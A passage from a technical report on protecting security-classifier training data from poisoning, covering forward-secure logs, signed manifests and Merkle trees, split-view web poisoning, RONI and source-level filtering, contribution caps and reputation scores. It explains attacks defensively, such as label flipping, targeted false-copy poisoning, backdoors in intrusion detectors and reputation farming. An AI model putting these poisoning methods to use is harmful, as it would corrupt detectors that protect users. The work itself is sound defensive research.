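Changing any record changes every later h. But anyone can compute H, so an attacker who edits a record can recalculate the rest of the chain. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this with keys that the device destroys as it goes. In a simplified version of their scheme, the device and a trusted server start with the same secret key k_1. For each record the device computes a message authentication code (MAC), which only a holder of the key can produce, and then derives the next key:

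z_i = MAC(k_i, h_i) and k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

It erases k_i immediately. Nobody can feasibly run H backwards, so an attacker who finds k_5 can't work out k_4. This property is called forward security. The server still has k_1 and can derive every later key to check the log.

Suppose a log contains these four records when an attacker takes over the machine at 09:12.

| i | Record m_i | Chain value | Code |
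|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, agent starts | h_1 = H(h_0 ‖ m_1) | z_1 = MAC(k_1, h_1) |
| 2 | 09:05, program P arrives by email | h_2 = H(h_1 ‖ m_2) | z_2 = MAC(k_2, h_2) |
| 3 | 09:07, P changes a security setting | h_3 = H(h_2 ‖ m_3) | z_3 = MAC(k_3, h_3) |
| 4 | 09:10, P contacts an unknown server | h_4 = H(h_3 ‖ m_4) | z_4 = MAC(k_4, h_4) |

The attacker finds only k_5 in memory. He edits record 2 so that P appears to have come from a trusted installer. The stored h_2 no longer matches, so he recalculates h_2, h_3 and h_4 to make the chain consistent again. But he can't produce new codes for them, because the device has erased k_2, k_3 and k_4. The server derives k_2 from k_1, computes the code for the edited record, and finds that it differs from z_2.

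Deleting record 4 is harder to detect. The first three records still have correct hashes and codes, so the shortened log passes every test. The deletion can be detected only when the machine has to add another record. The new fourth record needs a code made with k_4, which the attacker doesn't have. A machine whose log really ended at record 3 would still have that key. But if the machine never contacts the server again, the server can't distinguish the deletion from a crash.

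Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the device write a closing record when a log ends normally and then erase the last key, so an attacker who arrives later can't shorten the log and close it again. They also suggest that machines store one another's latest chain values. If a second, uncompromised machine holds h_4, the attacker can't pass off a log of three records as complete.

The scheme does not protect record 5, because the attacker has k_5 and any false record he adds will pass verification. If he gets in just before the device replaces k_4, he can rewrite record 4 as well. Records written before a break-in can therefore remain usable as training data if investigators can date the break-in, which may be difficult. An intruder who stays unnoticed for a month can produce a month of false records that pass verification.

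A machine with a constant, reliable connection should send each record as it is written, which makes the local log much less important. For other machines, Schneier and Kelsey advise basing the interval between contacts on how often the vendor expects machines to be compromised. Another drawback of the shared key is that the server could forge the log. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) proposes publicly verifiable schemes, which would let a partner company check a log without receiving a secret it could use to forge one.

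### False data from genuine devices

A record can pass all these checks and still be false, like the verdict from the agent that the attacker installed on his own machine. A hardware key stops an attacker from copying a device's identity to another machine, but he can still use that identity on the compromised device. This limits how many devices he can submit false records from, unless he enrols his own, which can also pass attestation. *Internet 3.0* (2025), which proposes ranking AI agents by their usage records, warns of a similar problem, in which colluding participants fabricate activity and those who are caught return under new names.

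The vendor can respond by making each identity expensive. If an attacker wants to place p files a day, the vendor accepts at most c files a day from each device, and enrolling a device costs e, the attack costs

⌈p / c⌉ × e

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose c is 3 and each device must be a physical computer costing $200. Placing 300 files a day would take 100 computers and $20,000, whereas with free trial accounts and virtual machines it might cost almost nothing. But 11 files a day, enough for the 0.015% poison fraction that changed the verdict on a single app in the AndroVenom experiments, would take only four computers and $800. Enrolment costs discourage broad poisoning much more than targeted poisoning. The limit of three files also discards useful data from busy machines.

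Teleport's *Deploying tbot on Linux (TPM)* explains that each TPM chip has a unique built-in key that stays the same when someone reinstalls the operating system, and that some also have a certificate from the manufacturer. A vendor can therefore count chips instead of installations and refuse a chip it has already banned, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a new identity by reinstalling. But a permanent identifier also lets the vendor track a machine. Birkholz and colleagues mention a more private form of attestation that proves only that a device belongs to a large group, though in its simplest form this would prevent the vendor from counting devices.

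A genuine chip is not enough reason to admit a machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. A security vendor could ask each customer for a list of its machines. That would keep strangers from enrolling under the customer's account, but it wouldn't help if the customer is the attacker.

Independent sensors can expose some false records. If an endpoint agent reports that a file arrived from a certain server, the company's firewall should have logged a matching connection. An attacker who controls the computer can fake the download record but can't add a connection to the firewall's log. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* recommends keeping self-reports separate from independent observations so that a compromised reporter can't hide what others observed. The second sensor must be outside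 the attacker's control. Another program on the same computer doesn't qualify, and if the attacker owns the network, probably no sensor on it does.

Suppose firewalls cover 30% of the devices that send false records, and every false record from those devices lacks a matching connection. Then 300 false records a day would produce about 90 mismatches, but 11 would produce only about three. Clock errors and lost records also cause mismatches, so three a day could easily go unnoticed.

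Cross-checks between sensors don't expose a staged attack, because the activity really happened. An attacker can direct a made-up campaign at the vendor's honeypots, which will record real connections and files that any second sensor would confirm. A model trained on these accurate records may learn to treat the staged pattern as typical of real attacks.

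## Recording and verifying each step from collection to training

The sender's signature on a file protects only what the sender signed. After the file reaches the vendor's storage, the vendor adds a label, computes features and assigns the file to the training or test set. Anyone with write access can alter the label, features or assignment without touching the original file. To catch such changes, the vendor has to record the state of its data at a known time and compare it with what the training program reads weeks or months later.

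The basic tool is a cryptographic hash of each file, such as SHA-256. A hash stored beside the file offers little protection on its own, because an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. So the vendor lists the hashes in a manifest, a document describing the data set, and signs the manifest with a key the intruder doesn't have.

### What the manifest has to cover

Hashing the raw files does not protect the labels, because every file still matches its hash after someone changes "malicious" to "benign" in a label table. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) rates how exposed each stage of a training pipeline is and finds that the label tables, the feature list and the division into training and test data are much better targets than the raw recordings for an attacker who wants to relabel samples. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes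 a standard for signed histories of media files, notes in *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an attacker can poison a model even by changing the order in which it is trained on the data.

Code and configuration need hashes as well. If a labelling rule requires five antivirus detections, as in EMBER2024, a one-character edit from 5 to 50 would discard much of the malware. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in released AI applications, where developers often sign the model but not its templates and configuration files. Signing and checking the whole bundle would stop the paper's attack, which works through those unsigned files.

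Altered feature-extraction code is awkward because the vendor may hash and sign the false features it produces. One remedy is to run a clean copy of the code on n randomly chosen files and compare the results. If a share p of the samples has false features, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, 300 files give a 95% chance. With p at 0.015%, the same chance takes about 20,000 files.

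### VAMP: manifests that point to one another

In 2021, Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft Research built VAMP, a system of this kind that extends an earlier one for authenticating published images and video. A VAMP manifest contains an identifier for the object, the address of a master copy, the encoding, a copyright line, one or more hashes, and the manifest identifiers of any source objects. The publisher signs the manifest with a key backed by an ordinary certificate authority. Existing training programs might fail on a data file with extra text in it, so the manifest for training.csv, for example, can be stored in a separate file called training.csv.man.

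VAMP can hash a file whole or in fixed-length chunks, which several processors can check at once. It can also hash each minibatch, the group of samples that a neural network processes in one training step, so that the training program can recheck the data as it reads. But minibatch hashes depend on the minibatch size, and developers usually try several sizes, so the publisher has to compute a separate set of hashes for each.

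Pointers between manifests record lineage. In the invented vendor's case, the manifest for a feature table would point to the manifests for the raw files and the extraction code. The model's manifest would point to the feature table, the validation data (used to tune the model) and the training software. An investigator can follow these pointers from a released model back to the original files. VAMP also has a looser link for related versions of the same data, such as a data set and the three parts split from it.

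| Moment | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Creator of the data set | Hashes the data and labels, signs the manifest |
| Before training | Creator of the model | Checks signatures and hashes of training data, validation data and software |
| After training | Creator of the model | Hashes the model and signs its manifest |
| Before use | User of the model | Checks the model, and the data to be scored if it has a manifest |

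VAMP also writes each uploaded manifest, or its hash, to a distributed ledger, a shared record that outsiders can check. The ledger preserves the order of publication, which a signature alone can't do because the signer may have deliberately set the clock wrong.

Stokes and colleagues conclude only that VAMP mitigates one class of poisoning, changes made after the publisher has signed, although the paper's title refers to preventing poisoning. This protection depends on the large assumption that every computer running VAMP, its operating system and the certificate authorities are secure. They implemented VAMP as a web service but published no measurements of the overhead it adds to training or of how well it performs against an attack.

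### One file among 100,000

If the signed manifest is a plain list of hashes, checking one file against it requires the whole list. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. The vendor hashes each sample, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. Signing the root commits the vendor to every sample in the tree.

Dahme's design uses such a tree for training data. With i as the number of the sample and y_i as its label, each starting value, or leaf, is

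ℓ_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i(file) ‖ h_i(features))

The leaf therefore covers the label and the features as well as the file. The invented vendor's 100,000 daily files need a tree with 17 levels of pairing, which has room for 2¹⁷ = 131,072 leaves, because 16 levels would have room for only 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Padding fills the empty places.

Suppose a partner company wants proof that one file was in Tuesday's set. The vendor sends the 17 neighbouring hashes, s_1 to s_17, that the file's leaf meets on its way up. The partner computes the leaf itself, sets v_0 = ℓ_i, and calculates

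v_k = H(v_(k−1) ‖ s_k) for k = 1 to 17

swapping the two parts wherever the neighbour is on the left. If v_17 equals the signed root, the file was in the set with that label and those features. The proof takes 17 × 32 = 544 bytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes for the full list of hashes. If someone has changed the label since Tuesday, the leaf differs, every value above it differs, and v_17 no longer matches.

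A Merkle proof of membership doesn't show that the set is complete. If someone removes 300 files before the vendor computes the root, the remaining files will still pass every membership check. The vendor can catch the removal by comparing the number of leaves in the tree with the number of files logged at intake.

In Dahme's design, the training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the root doesn't match. The signature uses ML-DSA-65, a quantum-resistant NIST standard, because an attacker with a future quantum computer could break today's common signature schemes and forge old manifests. Publishing each root in an append-only log when it is created also helps expose forgeries, because a manifest forged years later would have no log entry from the right date.

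The paper's experiments use the sounds of vehicles at road junctions. Changing 48 labels from truck to car, out of about 9,600 clips, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The poison fraction of 0.5% makes the attack look smaller than it was, because those 48 clips were about 26% of all the truck clips in the training data. The figures are also inconsistent, since at the highest setting the attack relabels 192 truck clips out of a stated total of about 182.

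The tree works on any kind of file, so it can be used for malware unchanged. The reason the attack went unnoticed also applies to malware. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying all of it lowers overall accuracy by at most β, provided the other classes are unaffected. A malware family that makes up 0.1% of the test files could therefore escape detection entirely while lowering overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The success rate doesn't carry over to malware, and Dahme does not report the defence's overhead.

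### The 2025 joint guidance

Official guidance now recommends much of this recording and verification. In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security*. It is written for organisations that use AI in their operations, in particular government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its best practices are not legally binding, and they include a rough rule for distinguishing drift from poisoning.

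It recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only record of changes, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. Organisations should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Each lasting change to an item is recorded as a new entry that describes what changed. At the invented vendor, an analyst who corrects a label would leave the old label in place and add a signed entry with the new one.

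The guidance also recommends checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database. Taken literally, this check is too weak, because a certificate identifies the holder of a key but doesn't show whether the data has changed. The program must also recompute the hashes to detect changes.

Aborting does little harm if the audit takes no more than a few weeks, because the vendor can keep the current model in service meanwhile. A check that often fails for harmless reasons is more dangerous, since staff may learn to override it.

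### When the content behind an address changes

A hash is most obviously useful when a data set consists of web addresses. The publisher labels the content at each address, and users download it themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content behind the old labels, which they call split-view poisoning. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten data sets they examined.

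The remedy is for the publisher to include a hash of the content as it first appeared, so that the user's download tool can hash what arrives and discard anything that doesn't match. Six of the ten data sets added SHA-256 hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. But hashes help only if the download tool checks them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face data sets that already had hashes, and found that only one script per data set checked them.

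Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original contents of a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the other online images had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

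The problem is smaller for malware. If a partner identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a substitute can't pass as the original, and a program that differs by one byte counts as a different program. Lists of phishing pages are more exposed because the page at an address may change within hours. A vendor that trains on them should store and hash its own copy of each page when it assigns the label.

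### Tools, adoption and cost

Most ready-made tools come from software security. One is in-toto, a framework for signed statements about each step in making a product. Users of in-toto can specify who may carry out each step and in what order, as Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller explain in *Atlas* (2025). A vendor could use it to reject any training set unless the intake server signed the files and the labelling team then signed the labels. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of protection for software production. Version 1.2 has one track for source code and another for the build process. Both tracks suit feature-extraction code, but neither is designed for data sets.

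*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for signing finished models. The signature covers a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model's directory. The same method would work for a directory of training data. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described covering data sets as a future goal of the project. That July, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) presented an extension to data sets.

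Adoption is uneven even for models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that people who deploy models still have to set up signature checking by hand. For training data, C2PA has taken up VAMP's idea and published example manifests, but this is not evidence that security vendors use them.

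*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured the time and storage needed to authenticate data while a training program loads it. On an ordinary processor, the checks took 41% of the time spent loading and preparing a set of small images, and 76% for a set of short texts. On a graphics processor, the system cut these shares to 13% and 5%. Storing a hash and a source for every sample added 5% to 6.5% to the size of the data.

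Hashing would add little work for the invented vendor. The features for a month's 2.25 million labelled samples would take up about 23 gigabytes, at four bytes for each of EMBER2024's 2,568 features. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model of several gigabytes on an ordinary processor, so hashing the whole feature table would take a minute or two. The raw files are larger, but the vendor can hash them as they arrive.

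Spoczynski and colleagues obtain stronger evidence by running each step in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can attest to the code inside it. Each step produces a signed record of its inputs, outputs and software, which includes the hash of the previous record. These records expose a swapped extraction program that a plain manifest might miss. In preliminary tests that adapted existing language models, training took less than 8% longer with these protections. Support for attestation on graphics processors was still incomplete.

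### Where valid records fail

Most of the poisoning experiments described earlier would pass all these checks. For example, a manifest would record AndroVenom's altered apps with their false labels. Carlini and colleagues describe a version of this problem for Wikipedia, whose public snapshots follow a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it. They estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, assuming no other defences such as limits on editing. A hash of the snapshot would detect only changes made after the poisoned text was saved.

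Waiting before finalizing the data helps more. On the English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of harmful edits reversed in time from about 50% to 90%. Re-scanning malware after 30 or 90 days works similarly. A vendor can hash each file on arrival and add the later verdict as a new signed entry, so the file is protected while the vendor waits for a better label.

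A thief with the signing key can alter the data, compute a new root and sign it. VAMP's threat model excludes this case. If the vendor publishes each day's root in a log outside the thief's control, a replacement root for an earlier day will stand out, but the log won't reveal false data that the thief signs as a new day's data. Sigstore, a widely used signing service, reduces the risk by issuing certificates that expire quickly, so developers have no long-lived key to lose. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) counts 46 million signatures in the 13 months after Sigstore's release in 2021. But developers prove who they are through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, so a thief who takes over that account can also obtain valid certificates.

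Authorised insiders can tamper with models or labels without stealing anything. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, and blame a lack of authenticity checks. That explanation is only partly convincing, because a malicious change still carries a valid signature if the employee's job includes changing models or labels. Signed revisions show who made a change, which may deter some people and helps investigators find everything else that person changed. To prevent such changes, the vendor needs a second person, using a separate account, to approve large or unusual relabellings.

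Append-only records also conflict with duties to delete data. Telemetry can contain names, addresses and private documents, and privacy law or a customer's contract may require the vendor to erase them. NSA's guidance acknowledges that organisations may need to delete older material but doesn't explain how to do so with an append-only database. The vendor can keep only hashes in the permanent log and store the data elsewhere. It can then delete a file but leave its leaf in the tree, so the old root still verifies. However, someone could guess a short item, such as an email address, and confirm the guess by hashing it. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the data. The leftover hash may still legally count as personal data.

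Gan and Ghodsi use another construction, a lattice hash, that makes deletion simpler. It adds up the hashes of all the samples, so for a data set S and a sample x in it,

LtHash(S without x) = LtHash(S) − LtHash({x})

To delete a record, the vendor can subtract its hash from the total and sign the result, without rehashing the other records. Because the order of the samples doesn't affect the sum, the program can also check shuffled data from several sources. But easy removal could help an insider disguise the deletion of inconvenient malware samples as a privacy request. Each deletion therefore needs its own signed entry with the reason and the deleted sample's label, so that an auditor can notice repeated deletions from the same malware family.

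## Judging data by the source it came from

A lineage record shows which source supplied each file in a training set. Investigators usually consult it after something has gone wrong, but it is also useful before training. An attacker normally controls only some of a vendor's sources, so his files are concentrated in those. The vendor can therefore test whether its model would classify better without the files from a particular device, account or partner. This test was developed from an older one that examines one sample at a time.

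### The effect of one sample

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), the paper that showed how spam full of ordinary words could ruin a spam filter. RONI trains a filter with and without a message and rejects the message if the filter gets worse. Let S be a small training set, V a validation set with known labels, and e(S, V) the number of mistakes that a filter trained on S makes on V. The impact of a message Q is

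I(Q) = average of [ e(S ∪ {Q}, V) − e(S, V) ]

over several random choices of S and V. If I(Q) is above a threshold, Q stays out of the training data.

Nelson and colleagues used 20 messages for S, 50 for V, and five random draws. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. But these attack messages were unusually easy to catch, because a single one could contain tens of thousands of words and so affect almost all legitimate mail.

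RONI failed against a narrower attack, in which the spam contains the words of one legitimate message the attacker wants blocked, such as a competitor's bid. That message has not arrived yet, so the damage doesn't show up in tests on the validation set.

Computing time is another obstacle. The invented vendor keeps 2.25 million labelled files a month. Five draws per file would mean training more than 11 million models, which at one second each would take a single processor about 130 days. The effect of one file may also be too small to measure. With a trusted set of 1,000 files, the smallest measurable change is one verdict, or 0.1 percentage points, and one poisoned file among millions will usually change no verdicts.

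Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed a targeted attack around this weakness. Each poisoned file keeps its correct label and does almost no harm alone. Against an Android malware detector, the attack succeeded in half of all attempts, using 77 poisoned apps on average. RONI often ran out of time, and in the 97 successful attacks where it finished, it flagged none of the poisoned apps. A variant that was given the app the model had misclassified undid 15% of the attacks. This was a hard test for RONI, since the attacker knew everything about the model and the defender had no clean data to test on.

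### Testing a whole source

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM proposed testing all the data from one source together, so that the effects of many poisoned samples add up. The defender chooses what counts as a source, such as a device, a user account, a location or a version of firmware (the software built into a device). If an attacker got in through a flaw in one firmware version, grouping by version puts all the attacker's data in one group.

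The method assumes that nobody can forge the record of where data came from, and that the attacker controls only some of the groups. The attacker can freely change features and labels within those groups.

One version of the method uses a trusted set T. Let U be the untrusted training data, D_i the part of U from source i, and A(X, T) the accuracy on T of a model trained on X.

1. Divide U into groups D_1 to D_k, one for each source.
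2. For source i, train one model on U and another on U without D_i.
3. If A(U without D_i, T) > A(U, T), mark the source as poisoned and delete D_i from U.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next source, using what remains of U.

This takes about one new model per source, where RONI needs at least one per sample.

The other version works without a trusted set, so the untrusted data has to provide the test as well.

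1. Split each source's data at random, putting half in a training set R and half in an evaluation set E.
2. For source i, train one model on R and another on R without that source's half.
3. Test both models on E, leaving out the data from source i.
4. If the model trained without source i does better, delete that source's data from both R and E.

The paper's written description is a better guide for implementation than its pseudocode, which appears to contain a misprint in the last step. As printed, that step would keep the suspect source's evaluation data and delete the other sources' data.

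### Why the evaluation set matters

Baracaldo and colleagues explain step 3 with a small simulation. They generated 200 legitimate points, each with a number x and a label of 0 or 1. The probability of label 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the correct boundary between the labels is at x = 0. A compromised source then added 10 points at x = 10 and 20 points at x = 1, all labeled 0. They used half of the data for training and half for evaluation.

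A logistic regression model trained on all the data put the boundary at 2.84. Without the compromised source's training data, the boundary moved to −0.20, very close to the correct one. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% when the source's other points stayed in the evaluation set. About ten of those points were at x = 1 with the false label 0. The bad model also predicted 0 there and was marked correct, while the better model predicted 1 and was marked wrong. When the researchers removed the source's data from the evaluation set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the method correctly identified the source as compromised.

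*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same group, showed that two sources can still shield each other from detection. In another simulation, source A contributed 40 points at x = 5 and source B contributed 40 at x = 2.5, again all with the label 0. Together they moved the boundary to 4.54. Testing A removes A's points from the evaluation set but leaves B's in. As the boundary moves back, the model's predictions start to disagree with B's false labels, so measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78% and A passes. B can similarly make an honest source look malicious.

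But B does fail its own test, so the researchers suggest re-checking the other sources each time one fails. In the worst case, this raises the number of models for k sources from about k to about k², or from 1,000 to a million for 1,000 sources. Starting with the sources whose data lies closest to the suspicious boundary would save some of that work.

### Results against RONI

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of devices that each sent the same number of data points, all poisoned if the device was compromised and all clean if it was honest. They targeted a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, using two attacks published in 2012. One attack was on artificial data with two features, and the other was on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 0. They compared their method with a later version of RONI that is calibrated on trusted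 samples.

With ten honest and two compromised devices, the attack on the artificial data lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The source test needed 120 trusted data points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it removed nearly all the damage. RONI did poorly even with more trusted data. On the digits, the source test helped considerably with 90 trusted points, while RONI needed at least 120.

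The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the artificial data, with 50 points per device. Random guessing would average 50%.

| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Source test | Calibrated RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 93.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 92.6 | 50.2 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| 70% | 91.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 |

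With 10% of devices compromised, the source test did more harm than good, probably because this version removes a source if doing so improves accuracy at all. The test will therefore remove some honest devices by chance, losing 50 good points each time, while a mistaken removal by RONI loses only one.

The evidence on what happens when most devices are compromised is inconsistent. According to the 2017 paper, neither method helps once half of the devices are compromised, which matches its results with 100 points per device. But with 10, 50 or 70 points per device, the source test still improved accuracy when 50% and 60% of devices were compromised. The rise from 73.0% to 83.3% in the table as the attack grows is also odd, and suggests that the results varied a lot between runs. There is good reason to expect problems at this level, because both of the models being compared have learned mostly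 from poisoned data. The paper suggests training on trusted data alone and then checking whether adding a source makes the model worse, but reports no test of this.

The follow-up added a threshold for marking a source as poisoned. To set it, the defender trains models with and without a batch of trusted data the size of one source's contribution, and records how much accuracy changes. After 20 trials, the defender marks a source as poisoned only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With this rule and 300 trusted points, the method improved the model even when 70% of the devices were compromised. The version without a trusted set, tested on the digits, stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned.

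One standard deviation is a low threshold for a large vendor. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest sources will exceed it by chance, or 1,600 of 10,000. At three standard deviations, only about 14 honest sources will exceed the threshold, but weaker poison will get through.

None of these experiments used security data, and both attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. Newer attacks on security models need far less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. They defend against this by looking for suspicious features and changes in the model's behaviour. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), which tests attacks on malware detectors, uses filters that remove the most suspicious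 samples from each class. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) proposes anomaly filtering and checks on features. None of these defences groups data by source, and there seems to be no published test from 2024 to 2026 of a source-based filter on malware, spam or intrusion data. Research on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, may offer closer comparisons.

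### Choosing what counts as a source

Suppose the invented vendor's 40,000 daily endpoint files come from 10,000 machines. Each machine then sends four files a day, or 120 a month, and removing a suspect machine's files from a training set of 2.25 million would have no visible effect. For such cases, the follow-up proposes training small models on 10 to 20 randomly chosen sources, with and without the suspect, then repeating this with new random picks and averaging the results. Among 20 other machines, the suspect supplies nearly 5% of the data, so its influence is much easier to see. However, a malware classifier trained on about 2,400 files will be poor and erratic, so the vendor may need many repetitions to get a stable average.

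The public sharing service has the opposite problem. If the vendor can't tell the service's uploaders apart, the service counts as a single source that supplies 30,000 files a day. A few hundred poisoned files would hardly affect the result for the whole group, and the vendor would lose 30% of its intake by removing the group. The test is useful here only if the service passes on a stable identifier for each uploader.

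RONI can still miss targeted attacks when data is grouped by source. The five false copies of TikTok in the AndroVenom experiments hardly changed the detection of other malware, so removing their source would barely improve overall accuracy. A vendor can add the programs whose blocking would do the most damage to its trusted set and check the verdict on each one separately. If a complaint later reveals a target that wasn't in the set, the vendor can retrain without each source in turn and see which removal corrects the verdict. *UTrace* (2024) is part of a line of research on tracing poisoning to its origin in this way, and covers models that several parties train together.

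### Contribution caps

A cap limits how many files each account may add to the training data, so it works without anyone identifying the attacker. If he controls m accounts and each may contribute c files, he can add at most m × c files. In a training set of N files, his poison fraction is at most

(m × c) / N

With a cap of five files a day per account, three accounts can still supply 15 of the vendor's 100,000 daily files, or 0.015%. The targeted attack by Lan and colleagues used the same poison fraction, which amounted to only five files. If the number of files matters more than their share, a single account could supply enough without exceeding its cap. Controlling 1% of the daily intake would take 200 accounts.

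A cap's time period matters as much as its number of files. Over a 30-day month, a daily cap of five lets three accounts add 450 files. Their share of the data is still 0.015%, but the region around one targeted app could contain 450 false copies instead of 15. A cap of five files a month would prevent that, but it would also discard 115 of the 120 files that an average honest machine sends. The vendor could instead limit only nearly identical files from one account, which might discard fewer honest files, since few honest users send five slightly different versions of the same app. An attacker would then need five accounts to send five versions, one from each.

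### Poison spread thinly or mixed with good data

Spreading poisoned data over several accounts also weakens the source test. Suppose one false copy of an app is enough to give that app the wrong verdict, and the attacker places five. If all five come from one account, removing that account corrects the verdict. If they come from five accounts, removing any one leaves four copies and the verdict stays wrong, so all five accounts pass. Re-checking doesn't help because no account fails the first check.

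Testing against small random groups should work better here, although Baracaldo and colleagues proposed it for a different reason. If the vendor picks 20 other machines out of 10,000, the chance of including one of the suspect's four accomplices is about 0.8%. Nearly every comparison would measure the effect of the suspect's file alone. This still works only if the trusted set contains the targeted app and the model learns from a single copy, which many models won't do.

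The IBM experiments also didn't cover sources that mix good and bad data. Suppose an account's honest files raise accuracy by 0.3 points and its poisoned files lower it by 0.2. Removing the account would make the model 0.1 points worse, so the account would pass the test. A malware author can easily arrange this, because he has new malware that no other source can supply. The vendor could divide each account's files by date or type and test the parts separately, but this requires training more models, and each part would affect accuracy less.

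### Reputation

A vendor can also trust sources according to their past record. In a simple version, g is the number of a source's earlier files whose labels later checks confirmed, and b is the number whose labels turned out to be wrong. The source's reputation is

r = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A new account starts with r = 0.5, and one with 98 confirmed files and no errors has r = 0.99. The vendor can use r to set the account's cap or to weight its files in training.

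An attacker can exploit this score by patiently building a good reputation first. If the account with 98 good files then sends five poisoned ones, its reputation falls only from 0.99 to 0.94, even if the vendor discovers all five. The score would react faster if old files counted for less or each error carried a heavy penalty, but heavy penalties would also punish honest sources for their mistakes. For example, a customer who reported one of EMBER2024's initially undetected files as harmless would have made an honest mistake.

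The score also reflects only the errors that the vendor finds, so a clean-label sample improves the attacker's record. A spoofed app does too if antivirus products still flag it at the next scan.

Attackers can skip the waiting by taking over an account that already has a good record. Suciu and colleagues simulated this against a system that uses Twitter posts to predict which software flaws will be exploited. Their attacker used established accounts that were hijacked or bought on the black market. The attack succeeded only 6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the system's other features, which came from vulnerability databases that the accounts couldn't alter. Similarly, an attack on a system that predicts data breaches succeeded in 63% of attempts in one scenario but in only 5% when the attacker could influence fewer of the features. The invented vendor therefore has reason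 to combine an account's report on a file with evidence that the account can't change, such as the vendor's own sandbox analysis.

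## Monitoring the volume and make-up of incoming data

Testing a source by retraining the model without it takes many training runs, but a vendor can count the files from each source every hour without training anything. The counts also show when data disappears. They can't show whether a label is true, so their main use is to help analysts decide where to look.

### What to count

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists completeness, freshness and consistency among the usual dimensions of data quality. A security vendor checks completeness by looking for missing fields and sensors that have stopped reporting, and freshness by looking for late records. Consistency often means that one column determines another, so two records with the same file hash should have the same file size. An attacker can send records that meet all three standards, so the vendor also has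 to count the records from each sender and the records with each label.

| Count, for each source | What a rise can mean | What a fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A flood of poisoned files, or a real outbreak | Disabled sensors, or a broken feed |
| New contributors | An attacker's accounts, or a new customer | A fault in enrolment |
| Share of malicious labels | Label spoofing, or a malware campaign | Malware that passes as harmless, or a new feed of clean software |
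| Label changes, in each direction | Tampering, or an antivirus product correcting itself | A stalled re-scan |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | Variants of one original, or repeated uploads | A fault in the matching software |
| Missing fields | Stripped metadata, or a software bug | A repair, or invented values in place of gaps |
| Late records | Backdated records, or laptops coming back online | A server that discards late data |
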